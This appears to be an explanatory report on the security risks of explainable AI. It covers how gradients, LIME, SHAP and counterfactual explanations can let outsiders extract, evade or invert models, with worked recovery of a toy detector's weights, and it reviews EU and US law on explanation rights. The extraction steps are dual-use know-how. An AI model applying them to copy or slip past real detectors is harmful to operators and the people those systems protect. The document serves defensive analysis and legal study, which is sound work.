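# Security risks of explainable AI in critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, healthcare and law enforcement

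## What an AI explanation reveals and how an attacker can obtain it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that gives people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models. Such a model takes input variables, called features, such as a blood pressure reading or the length of a network packet, and returns a score or a label. Engineers fit the model to training data. The trained model may have millions of internal parameters, too many for anyone to follow by eye. An explanation adds information about why the model gave its output. Most explanations are post-hoc, which means a separate method computes them after training. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read directly.

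Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and a lack of fatigue as a reason against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to judge the prediction. Security analysts want reasons because they have to decide which alarms are real. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a study by Mahbooba and colleagues in which rule-based explanations raised the rate at which analysts validated alerts from 61% to 94%. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin describes helping to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the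 results exposed faulty data and false assumptions and led to much larger gains. Operators also have to watch for process models that drift over time, a risk named in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cyber-defence agency CISA and its partners on the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes affected people's right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, and the research programme AlgoSoc lists law enforcement among the areas this right covers.

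Attackers, like doctors and analysts, usually do not know how a model turns inputs into outputs. A list of the traffic statistics that triggered an alarm helps an analyst dismiss a false alarm, but it also helps an intruder see what to change to avoid detection. How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on the kind of explanation.

### Explanation methods, worked on one small model

Take a model with two features, *a* and *b*, which computes the score

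$$f(a,b) = 2a + b - 8$$

and flags an input whenever the score is above zero. The input (3, 4) scores 6 + 4 − 8 = 2, so the model flags it. The average input is (2, 2), which scores −2 and passes.

The gradient is how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Here it is (2, 1) everywhere, so one more unit of *a* adds 2 to the score and one more unit of *b* adds 1. For any linear model the gradient is the list of weights, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). In a deep image classifier the gradient differs from image to image, but a single backward pass through the network computes it. The paper turns it into a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output, by keeping the size of each pixel's gradient and dropping the sign. For the small model the map would be (2, 1) even if the weight on *b* were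 −1, so the map shows where the model is sensitive but not whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the score.

Large values on such a map mark the pixels where the smallest change moves the score most, so the map is close to a list of pixels to alter for someone who wants a different classification. The map may be less useful to its intended reader. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

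LIME explains a single output without access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues make altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They collect the model's output on each copy and fit a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Suppose that on the small model "off" means that a feature takes its average value. The four possible copies are then (3, 4), (2, 4), (3, 2) and (2, 2), with scores 2, 0, 0 and −2. Starting from −2 and adding 2 for each feature that is switched on reproduces all four scores, so LIME's weights are 2 and 2. On a curved model the fit would hold only near the chosen input, and a feature that matters there may matter little elsewhere. Each LIME explanation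 also summarizes many of the model's answers, since a typical run in the 2016 paper used 5,000 altered copies.

SHAP splits one output into a contribution from each feature, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the split as a sum:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

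Here $\phi_0$ is the base value, the output one would expect without knowing any of the features; $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature *i*; and *M* is the number of features. To find the contributions, bring the features in one at a time, note how much each one moves the expected output, and average over every possible order. The small model starts from its base value of −2. Bringing in *a* = 3 moves the score to 0, and bringing in *b* = 4 moves it to 2. The reverse order gives the same two steps, so the SHAP values are (2, 2), and −2 + 2 + 2 = 2 as the formula requires. For a linear model with independent features each value is the weight times the distance from the average, here 2 × (3 − 2) and 1 × (4 − 2). (Anyone checking this against Lundberg and Lee's corollary for linear models will find that it gives the base value as the model's constant term. That would be −8 here, and the sum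 would come to −4. Their general definition gives the correct −2.)

The gradient was (2, 1), while the SHAP values are (2, 2), because *b* has half the weight of *a* but is twice as far from its average. A SHAP value therefore depends on both the model and the particular person or file being examined, so someone who knows the weights and the averages can calculate the private input from the SHAP values.

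The values also depend on what counts as average. If the comparison point (2, 2) is replaced with (1, 4), which also scores −2, the SHAP values for the same input become (4, 0), with all the credit on *a*. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive split that satisfies three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature whose effect grows never loses credit. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof applies only after someone has chosen how to score an input with missing features, and that this choice changes the SHAP values. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examines a related weakness by adding exact duplicates of features to malware data. Credit can then pass from a feature to its copy while the classifier stays as good as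 before. Two honest analysts can thus report different SHAP values for the same decision. This matters when the values enter a case file. The design in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, lets analysts use them to document a classification in a forensic report. The same paper cautions that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between features and predictions and cannot prove malicious intent.

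A counterfactual is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that an income of £30,000 led to refusal and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. The paper proposes such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without seeing the model's internal logic. On the small model, the flag disappears on the line 2*a* + *b* = 8. The shortest path from (3, 4) to that line runs directly against the gradient, (2, 1). Moving by −*t* × (2, 1) lowers the score by 5*t*. The score must fall by 2, so *t* = 0.4 is enough, and the nearest boundary point is (2.2, 3.6).

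Which point is nearest depends on the measure of distance. The point (2.2, 3.6) is nearest in a straight line. If distance is the sum of the changes to each feature (the city-block distance), the nearest point is (2, 4), which lowers *a* by 1 and leaves *b* unchanged. Wachter and colleagues prefer a weighted city-block distance because it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier for people to act on. Their experiment with law-school data shows how much the choice can matter. They asked what would have produced an average prediction for a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance score of 39. Straight-line distance without rescaling gave a grade average of 1.5 and an entrance score of 38.4. After rescaling for the spread of each feature, the result was 3.0 and 34.

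That paper's most important point for security is about adversarial perturbations, the small changes that make an image classifier fail. It calls one standard definition of these "a counterfactual by a different name", since both are the smallest change that alters the classification. The paper adds that the perturbed images often fall slightly outside the space of real images. So a counterfactual locates the decision boundary in feature space, the numbers a model takes as input, but doesn't show whether anyone can produce a real file, network connection or patient with those numbers.

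The methods so far explain single outputs. A global surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate another model across all its inputs. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes an algorithm that builds a surrogate as a decision tree. It generates new inputs, labels them with the original model, and uses the labels to choose each split. Each split is a test such as whether *a* is above 2.5, so the tree could only approximate the sloping boundary of the small model with steps. Surrogates are judged by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy agrees with the original. For two-class problems the paper uses F1, a related score that accounts for both missed and false positives. Measured against a random forest trained on breast cancer data, the tree reached an F1 of 0.957. An attacker can steal a model the same way, by choosing inputs,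 collecting answers and fitting a copy, and the paper itself calls its explanation method "model extraction".

A high-fidelity copy of a model may not work the way the original does. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. She prefers models that people can read directly. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Such a model is its own explanation, with perfect fidelity, so publishing it reveals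 the whole decision rule.

Operators can use several of these methods at once. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026) describes a security system for networked medical devices that includes SHAP, LIME, a form of saliency map and counterfactuals. Someone who receives all four could combine them.

### Attacks that use explanations and attacks that falsify them

In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues divide attacks involving AI explanations into two groups. In the first, the attacker uses a sufficiently accurate explanation against the model or against people in the data. In the second, the attacker tries to make somebody believe a false explanation. The two groups need different defences, because making explanations more accurate does not prevent attacks of the first kind and may help them.

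NIST (2025), the US standards institute, provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on models, and most of it also applies to attacks that use explanations. Model extraction copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Evasion alters an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. Poisoning tampers with training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor makes a model change its behaviour whenever a planted pattern appears, and an explanation can show the attacker which features that pattern should use. Membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is damaging if, for example, every record in the set belongs to a patient with the same disease. Attackers normally infer this from the model's confidence scores, but *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that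 they can use an explanation instead. Model inversion reconstructs a private record, or a hidden part of it, from what a model releases. NIST's privacy definitions concern training data, but explanations can also expose a record that was never in the training set, because the explanation of a decision about a new patient is computed from that patient's features.

Pachl and colleagues illustrate falsification with a CT scan. An attacker alters the image so slightly that the diagnosis stays the same, but the region highlighted as the reason for it moves, and the radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. Accuracy tests on the model would miss this because the prediction never changed. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, catalogue ten common attacks on explanations, which differ mainly in what the attacker tampers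 with. The attacker can change the input, as with the scan, or the data used to train the model or compute the explanation. The attacker can also adjust the model so that its predictions remain stable while its explanations change, or add a backdoor that produces a chosen explanation when triggered. Another option is to replace the explainer and leave the model unchanged.

Sometimes the attacker is the organisation that owns the model. It can use explanations to make an unfair model look fair, a practice named "fairwashing" in *Fairwashing* (2019). A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that a fairwashed explanation built for one group of people could also rationalise the model's later decisions about others.

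### Five routes to an explanation

Security researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the model. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, argue that these labels obscure what matters most when a system provides explanations. A service can keep its parameters secret and still return the full gradient with every answer. People would call that a black box, but each reply from the small model would contain both weights. Oksuz and colleagues therefore consider separately how the attacker obtains the explanation, and they found five routes in 25 studies of extraction, membership inference and inversion.

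1. The service releases it. The attacker sends a query and receives the explanation along with the answer, like any other user. The operator can limit who asks, how often, and how much detail comes back.
2. The attacker derives it. On the small model, suppose the service returns scores and no explanations. The attacker asks about (3, 4), (4, 4) and (3, 5), receives 2, 4 and 3, and reads off the gradient (2, 1) from the differences. Against complex models attackers run LIME themselves or train a surrogate and explain that. Switching off the explanation feature does not close this route.
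3. Someone discloses it second-hand. The service produces a legitimate explanation for one person, and another person later obtains it because the recipient shared it, or because of an interception or a breach of stored reports. Query limits are beside the point here, and the report needs the protection that one would give to the underlying record.
4. Insiders have it. Developers and auditors work with quantities that no outside user sees, such as influence scores, which estimate how much a given training record affected a prediction.
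5. The organisation publishes a summary model. Once a global surrogate is public, anyone can study it for as long as they like, and no later change to the service takes it back.

The routes differ in whose data are at stake. Someone who queries a service about their own record gets an explanation of data they already know. An attacker with a leaked report about a stranger can use their own queries to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then apply this to the stranger's report. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that any description of a threat state who sends the query, whose record it concerns, and who attacks. Their survey leaves out evasion and falsification. An evader could plausibly use any of the five routes, but someone who falsifies explanations needs a different kind of access that lets them tamper with the system or its inputs.

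### Marginal leakage

A study may report that an attacker armed with SHAP values copied a model almost perfectly. Whether the operator should stop releasing SHAP values depends on how well the attacker would have done without them. Marginal leakage is how much better an attack does with the explanation than the same attack without it. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

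where *A* is the attack and *M* a measure of its success, such as fidelity for a copied model. The attacker sees the model's ordinary output *o* and, in the first term only, the explanation *e*. Background knowledge *K* and the number of permitted queries *Q* must be the same in both terms. If *M* measures error, so that lower is better for the attacker, the sign reverses.

The small model shows why the conditions belong in the formula, since the same explanation adds different amounts of information under different conditions. If the service returns scores and allows one query, an attacker needs the gradient to learn either weight. With three queries, the gradient adds nothing, because the attacker can calculate it from three well-chosen scores. If the service returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", three queries are not enough, and the gradient is useful again.

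Published attacks often change several things at once. Oksuz and colleagues point to a membership-inference attack by Liu and colleagues, who used explanations to choose which parts of an image to disturb and then measured how the model's confidence fell. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training records while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a thousand. Liu and colleagues also ran a version that divided up and disturbed the images without using explanations, and it too beat the older attacks by a wide margin. Part of the success therefore came from the new way of querying the model, which attackers could still use if the operator withdrew every explanation.

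Yan and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, training copies of image classifiers with and without explanations under one experimental design. Adding explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 1.53 on pictures of clothing, compared with 9.25 and 7.45 on two sets of colour photographs. The same kind of explanation helped the attacker several times more on the harder tasks, so the gain measured on one model is a poor guide to the gain on another.

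Even in a matched comparison, researchers need to define a query carefully. One request for a LIME or SHAP explanation may trigger thousands of model evaluations inside the service. If a study counts that request as a single query, the attacker appears to have learned a great deal from very few queries. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of both requests and evaluations where they can.

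## Finding out which explanations the law requires

Measuring marginal leakage shows an operator how much an explanation weakens security, but the law determines whether the operator may withhold it. In the European Union, that depends on who is asking for the explanation and what kind of system produced the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions made with their personal data. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties according to risk, and its main rules on explanation apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Police forces have a separate data protection directive. These laws apply together, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves both the GDPR and the police directive intact, according to the marked-up text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

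### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer. An AI system can be high-risk under either of two provisions. Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, among them biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services. The Act gives affected people the right to an explanation only for Annex III systems.

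For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers "safety components" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Since July 2026 the Act has defined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on draft guidelines. It classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in power grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes a system that detects anomalies in the same data for a human operator to check, on the ground that this only enriches the operator's decision. These examples are hard to apply because one control-room detector could fit both descriptions. It would help an operator who relies on the exclusion to record what happens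 when the detector fails, because a system whose failure endangers people or property also meets the definition of a safety component.

Intrusion detection has a clearer exemption. Under Recital 55 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The Commission therefore excludes a system that watches a grid's communication network for malware and intruders and operates independently of the equipment controlling the physical grid. A detector that can also open a circuit breaker would not fit this description. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

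### What the people running a system must be able to understand

The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out the provider's duty to the deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Where applicable, its instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output (Article 13(3)(b)(iv)) and give information that helps deployers interpret that output (point (vii)). Providers must therefore document any explanation functions a system has, but the article does not prescribe a particular one. A system simple enough to understand directly could meet the duty without any post-hoc explanation method.

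According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the staff who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 14(4)(c) gives interpretation tools as an example of what helps people read an output correctly. When a remote biometric system identifies somebody, two competent people must each verify the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

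Article 15 sets security requirements for the same systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and "confidentiality attacks" among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate. The article doesn't mention explanations, but they can give attackers the information they need for model extraction, membership inference and model inversion, which are all naturally described as attacks on confidentiality. The provider must therefore give deployers enough information to interpret an output and also protect the system against people who misuse such information.

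Neither article ranks above the other. But Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so a provider could argue that a control-room operator needs to know which three sensors were behind an alarm, but not their exact weights. The argument would be weaker if staff needed the weights to tell a false alarm from a real one.

### What an affected person can ask for

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or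 fundamental rights.

The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, because Article 86 requires only that the deployer decided "on the basis of" the system's output. DATUREX's *Recital 171* page has slightly narrower wording, a decision "based mainly upon the output", which would exclude cases where the system was a minor factor. The recital adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which a letter stating only that an algorithm assisted the decision would be unlikely to do.

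Article 86 has three carve-outs:

- It excludes point 2 of Annex III, critical infrastructure. If a grid-safety system contributes to cutting off a household's electricity, the household cannot use Article 86 to find out why.
- EU law, or national law that complies with it, can create exceptions and restrictions. Article 86 itself does not list the permitted grounds.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. AlgoSoc reads this as giving priority to the GDPR, so that Article 86 matters mainly for decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not reach.

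In healthcare, limiting Article 86 to Annex III systems can give people a right to an explanation of a refused screening invitation but not of a diagnosis. The European Commission treats a public authority's system for assessing eligibility for mammograms as an Annex III use because it controls access to a healthcare service. A diagnostic system inside a medical device normally becomes high-risk through Annex I instead. The doctor who uses it should receive interpretable output under Article 13, but the patient has no Article 86 right. The GDPR may not help the patient either if the doctor makes a genuine decision of their own, though national medical law may still require the doctor to explain the diagnosis.

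### When the AI Act's duties start

The Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed most of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reports. Under the new Article 113, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's page *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The earlier date therefore applies to grid-safety components and police risk tools, and the later one to diagnostic devices. Systems already on the market may have even longer under a grace period in Article 111(2), which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses.

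The date for Article 86 is less certain, but probably nobody can rely on it before December 2027. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. However, Article 86 itself is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. A claimant could argue that the right has applied since 2 August 2026, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists. Article 113 does not settle the question. A cautious deployer would be ready to answer a request for an explanation now, especially as the GDPR may require an answer anyway.

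### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law with safeguards authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data also require explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the information they need to use these rights, namely "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

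A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it off. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, perform or end a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By analogy, a hospital that nearly always follows a risk score may still have a duty to explain decisions that a clinician has approved.

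In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU considered how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

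A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert added scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. Anyone with all of this information could rebuild much of the scoring model.

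The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The organisation must make clear which personal data it used, and it cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

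The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is demanding for anyone who uses post-hoc explanations. The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet's real profiling departed from equal weighting, the company had to explain how it reached the real result. An explanation drawn from a surrogate can also describe a process other than the one used, as ProPublica's account of COMPAS may have done. An operator who takes explanations from a surrogate therefore needs evidence that it describes the model that made the decision, and high fidelity alone is not enough.

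Counterfactuals are easy to understand, but a few of them together can reveal a whole decision rule. The model described earlier flags an input when 2*a* + *b* − 8 is above zero. A person at (3, 4) could receive a letter stating that they would have passed if *a* had been 2. Another, at (2, 6), could learn that they would have passed if *a* had been 1. Each letter reveals one point on the boundary, (2, 4) and (1, 6). If the two recipients compared letters and guessed that the rule was linear, they could recover the whole rule by drawing a line through those points. A model with more features would require more letters, and a curved boundary many more. Still, every counterfactual reveals something about the model, and this is the form of explanation that the Court singled out as potentially sufficient.

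### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can meet this test. An operator that returns full gradients to every customer would have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps to hide the weights.

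The CJEU held that a company cannot refuse an explanation on its own authority, even when it has a valid trade secret. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a business secret, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, protecting others should not result in "a refusal to provide all information".

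This procedure covers explanations that would show one patient another patient's record or let a competitor copy the model. It plausibly also covers explanations from which an attacker could infer whether a person's data was used to train the model. It is less clear whether it covers the risk that a fraudster will learn to evade a detector, because the ruling deals with trade secrets and the rights of others and does not create a general security exception. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national legislation restrict access for purposes that include public security and the prevention of crime, but a company cannot create such a restriction through its own policy. Without such legislation, the operator would have to show that the detection rule is itself a trade secret and give the authority evidence of the harm disclosure would cause. A measurement of marginal leakage would be useful evidence.

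### Police systems

Directive (EU) 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR when police and prosecutors process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Each member state implements it in national law. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect the person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Article 14 gives people access to their data, but not to the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR provides for. Only recital 38 mentions an explanation of the decision, as one of the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, and a recital is not binding by itself.

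The directive also lets national law allow police to delay, restrict or refuse information where this is necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect public security (Articles 13(3) and 15). Under Article 17, the person affected can ask the supervisory authority to check the processing on their behalf. The AI Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is in use does not override these limits, because Article 26(11) of that Act applies Article 13 of the directive to law enforcement instead.

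The AI Act also keeps the public from seeing how police systems work. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, providers of most Annex III systems must file a short description of the inputs and "operating logic" in a public EU database, along with the instructions for use. Those instructions include known circumstances that could affect the system's cybersecurity, so providers should write them knowing that attackers may read them. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are registered in a secure, non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. Entries there omit the operating logic and the instructions, so those officials would have to obtain them by other means. Critical infrastructure systems are registered at national level.

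According to Recital 59 of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, police AI that is not sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented could hamper the right to a fair trial, the right of defence and the presumption of innocence. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* argues that the Act's exceptions could significantly jeopardise defence rights in particular. Despite these exceptions, police must document each use of a system that identifies people from recorded biometric data, and they may not take an adverse legal decision based solely on its output. Supervisory authorities can ask for the documentation, but they do not receive operational details whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

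### The United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation like those in Article 86 and the GDPR. Duties to explain come from laws on particular sectors and from the states. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, entitles a rejected credit applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, adopted in 2025 with a compliance date of January 2027, let consumers ask a business about the logic behind certain significant decisions. The business may withhold trade secrets and information that would compromise its ability to deal with security incidents. These exceptions address the evasion problem more directly than the CJEU's ruling does. The regulations apply to businesses, so people who challenge police or government algorithms rely mainly on constitutional rights and the rules of court procedure.

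### Whether the law requires SHAP values, gradients or the model

None of the EU provisions above requires an organisation to give affected people SHAP values, gradients or the model itself. Article 13 lets the provider choose the method, Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, and the CJEU held that a formula alone is not an adequate explanation. SHAP values could help an organisation write its explanation, for instance by identifying which factors to name, but a table of them alone might not be intelligible enough to comply. An organisation that gives a plain account of the main reasons instead may therefore reduce leakage and comply better.

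A court or authority that has done the balancing can still order more disclosure in a particular case, and the ruling does not exclude technical details that a person needs to contest a decision. Under Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR, data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work, which could include the model. An operator can prepare for these possibilities by keeping a detailed technical record under restricted access and writing a separate explanation for the person affected.

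The table shows which explanations the law requires in the EU for each of the four sectors. The AI Act entries apply to high-risk systems from the dates given.

| Sector | Recipient | Duty | Permitted limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Staff who operate safety components | Interpretable output and human oversight (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14), from 2 December 2027 | No Article 86 right for affected people; registration at national level only |
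| Cybersecurity | People significantly affected by a solely automated decision, such as a customer locked out of an account | Meaningful information about the logic involved (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)), now | Tools used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components under the AI Act; trade secrets and others' data, after balancing by an authority or court |
| Healthcare | Clinicians who use AI in regulated medical devices | Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2028 | The Commission may limit these duties where product law gives equal or better protection (Article 2(13)) |
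| Healthcare | Patients | GDPR explanation of solely automated decisions, now; Article 86 for Annex III uses such as screening eligibility, probably from 2 December 2027 | Trade secrets and others' data, after balancing; no Article 86 right for systems that are high-risk only as medical devices |
| Law enforcement | Officers | Articles 13 and 14, from 2 December 2027 | Law may waive the two-person check on biometric matches |
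| Law enforcement | Suspects and other affected people | Information and access under Directive 2016/680, now; Article 86, probably from 2 December 2027 | National law may delay, restrict or refuse information to protect investigations or security; non-public register |

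## Testing whether explanations let an outsider copy the model

A counterfactual of the kind the CJEU suggested for CK reveals a point on the model's decision boundary. The risk depends on how many such explanations an outsider needs to build a working copy of the model. A competitor may want a copy to sell, while an intruder or fraudster wants one to practise on. Testing inputs on the real detector leaves log entries and may raise alarms. With a copy on their own computer, attackers can test millions of inputs unobserved and send the real system only those that got past the copy. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, make the same distinction between theft and reconnaissance and describe copying as a common first step towards model inversion and evasion.

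A thief mainly wants the copy to give right answers (accuracy), while someone rehearsing an attack wants it to make the same mistakes as the original (fidelity). When Aïvodji and colleagues copied a model trained on criminal records from Florida, the copies agreed with it on about 93% of people, although the model predicted re-offending correctly for only 66%.

### Recovering the small model

Suppose an attacker knows that the model described earlier is linear but does not know its three parameters, the two weights and the constant. The attacker asks about (3, 4) and receives the score, 2, and the gradient, (2, 1). The gradient gives the weights, and the constant follows by subtraction:

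$$2 - (2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4) = -8$$

One reply that includes an explanation is enough to copy the model perfectly, and would be even if the model had a thousand features. With scores alone, copying a model that size would take 1,001 replies, one per parameter.

Many services return a probability instead of a raw score, which hardly slows the attacker down. If the service uses the standard logistic function, the input (3, 4) gets a probability *p* of 0.881, and the gradient of that probability is (0.210, 0.105). Dividing the gradient by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.105, recovers the weights (2, 1). If the saliency map omits signs, the attacker needs one more query. Raising both features by 1 must change the score by 3, 1, −1 or −3, depending on the signs of the weights. The score at (4, 5) is 5, a rise of 3, so both weights are positive.

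Each SHAP value depends on both a feature's weight and its average, but two explanations are enough to separate them. The SHAP values are (2, 2) for the input (3, 4) and (4, 3) for the input (4, 5). Raising each feature by 1 increased the contribution of *a* by 2 and that of *b* by 1, so their weights are 2 and 1.

Now suppose the service returns only its decision and the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, (2.2, 3.6). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the step from (3, 4), (−0.8, −0.4), gives the ratio of the weights, 2 to 1. The line with those weights through (2.2, 3.6) is 2*a* + *b* = 8. The attacker cannot tell whether the score is 2*a* + *b* − 8 or ten times that, but both flag the same inputs. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual recovers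 a linear boundary in this way for any number of features, provided the distance measure is differentiable, as straight-line distance is.

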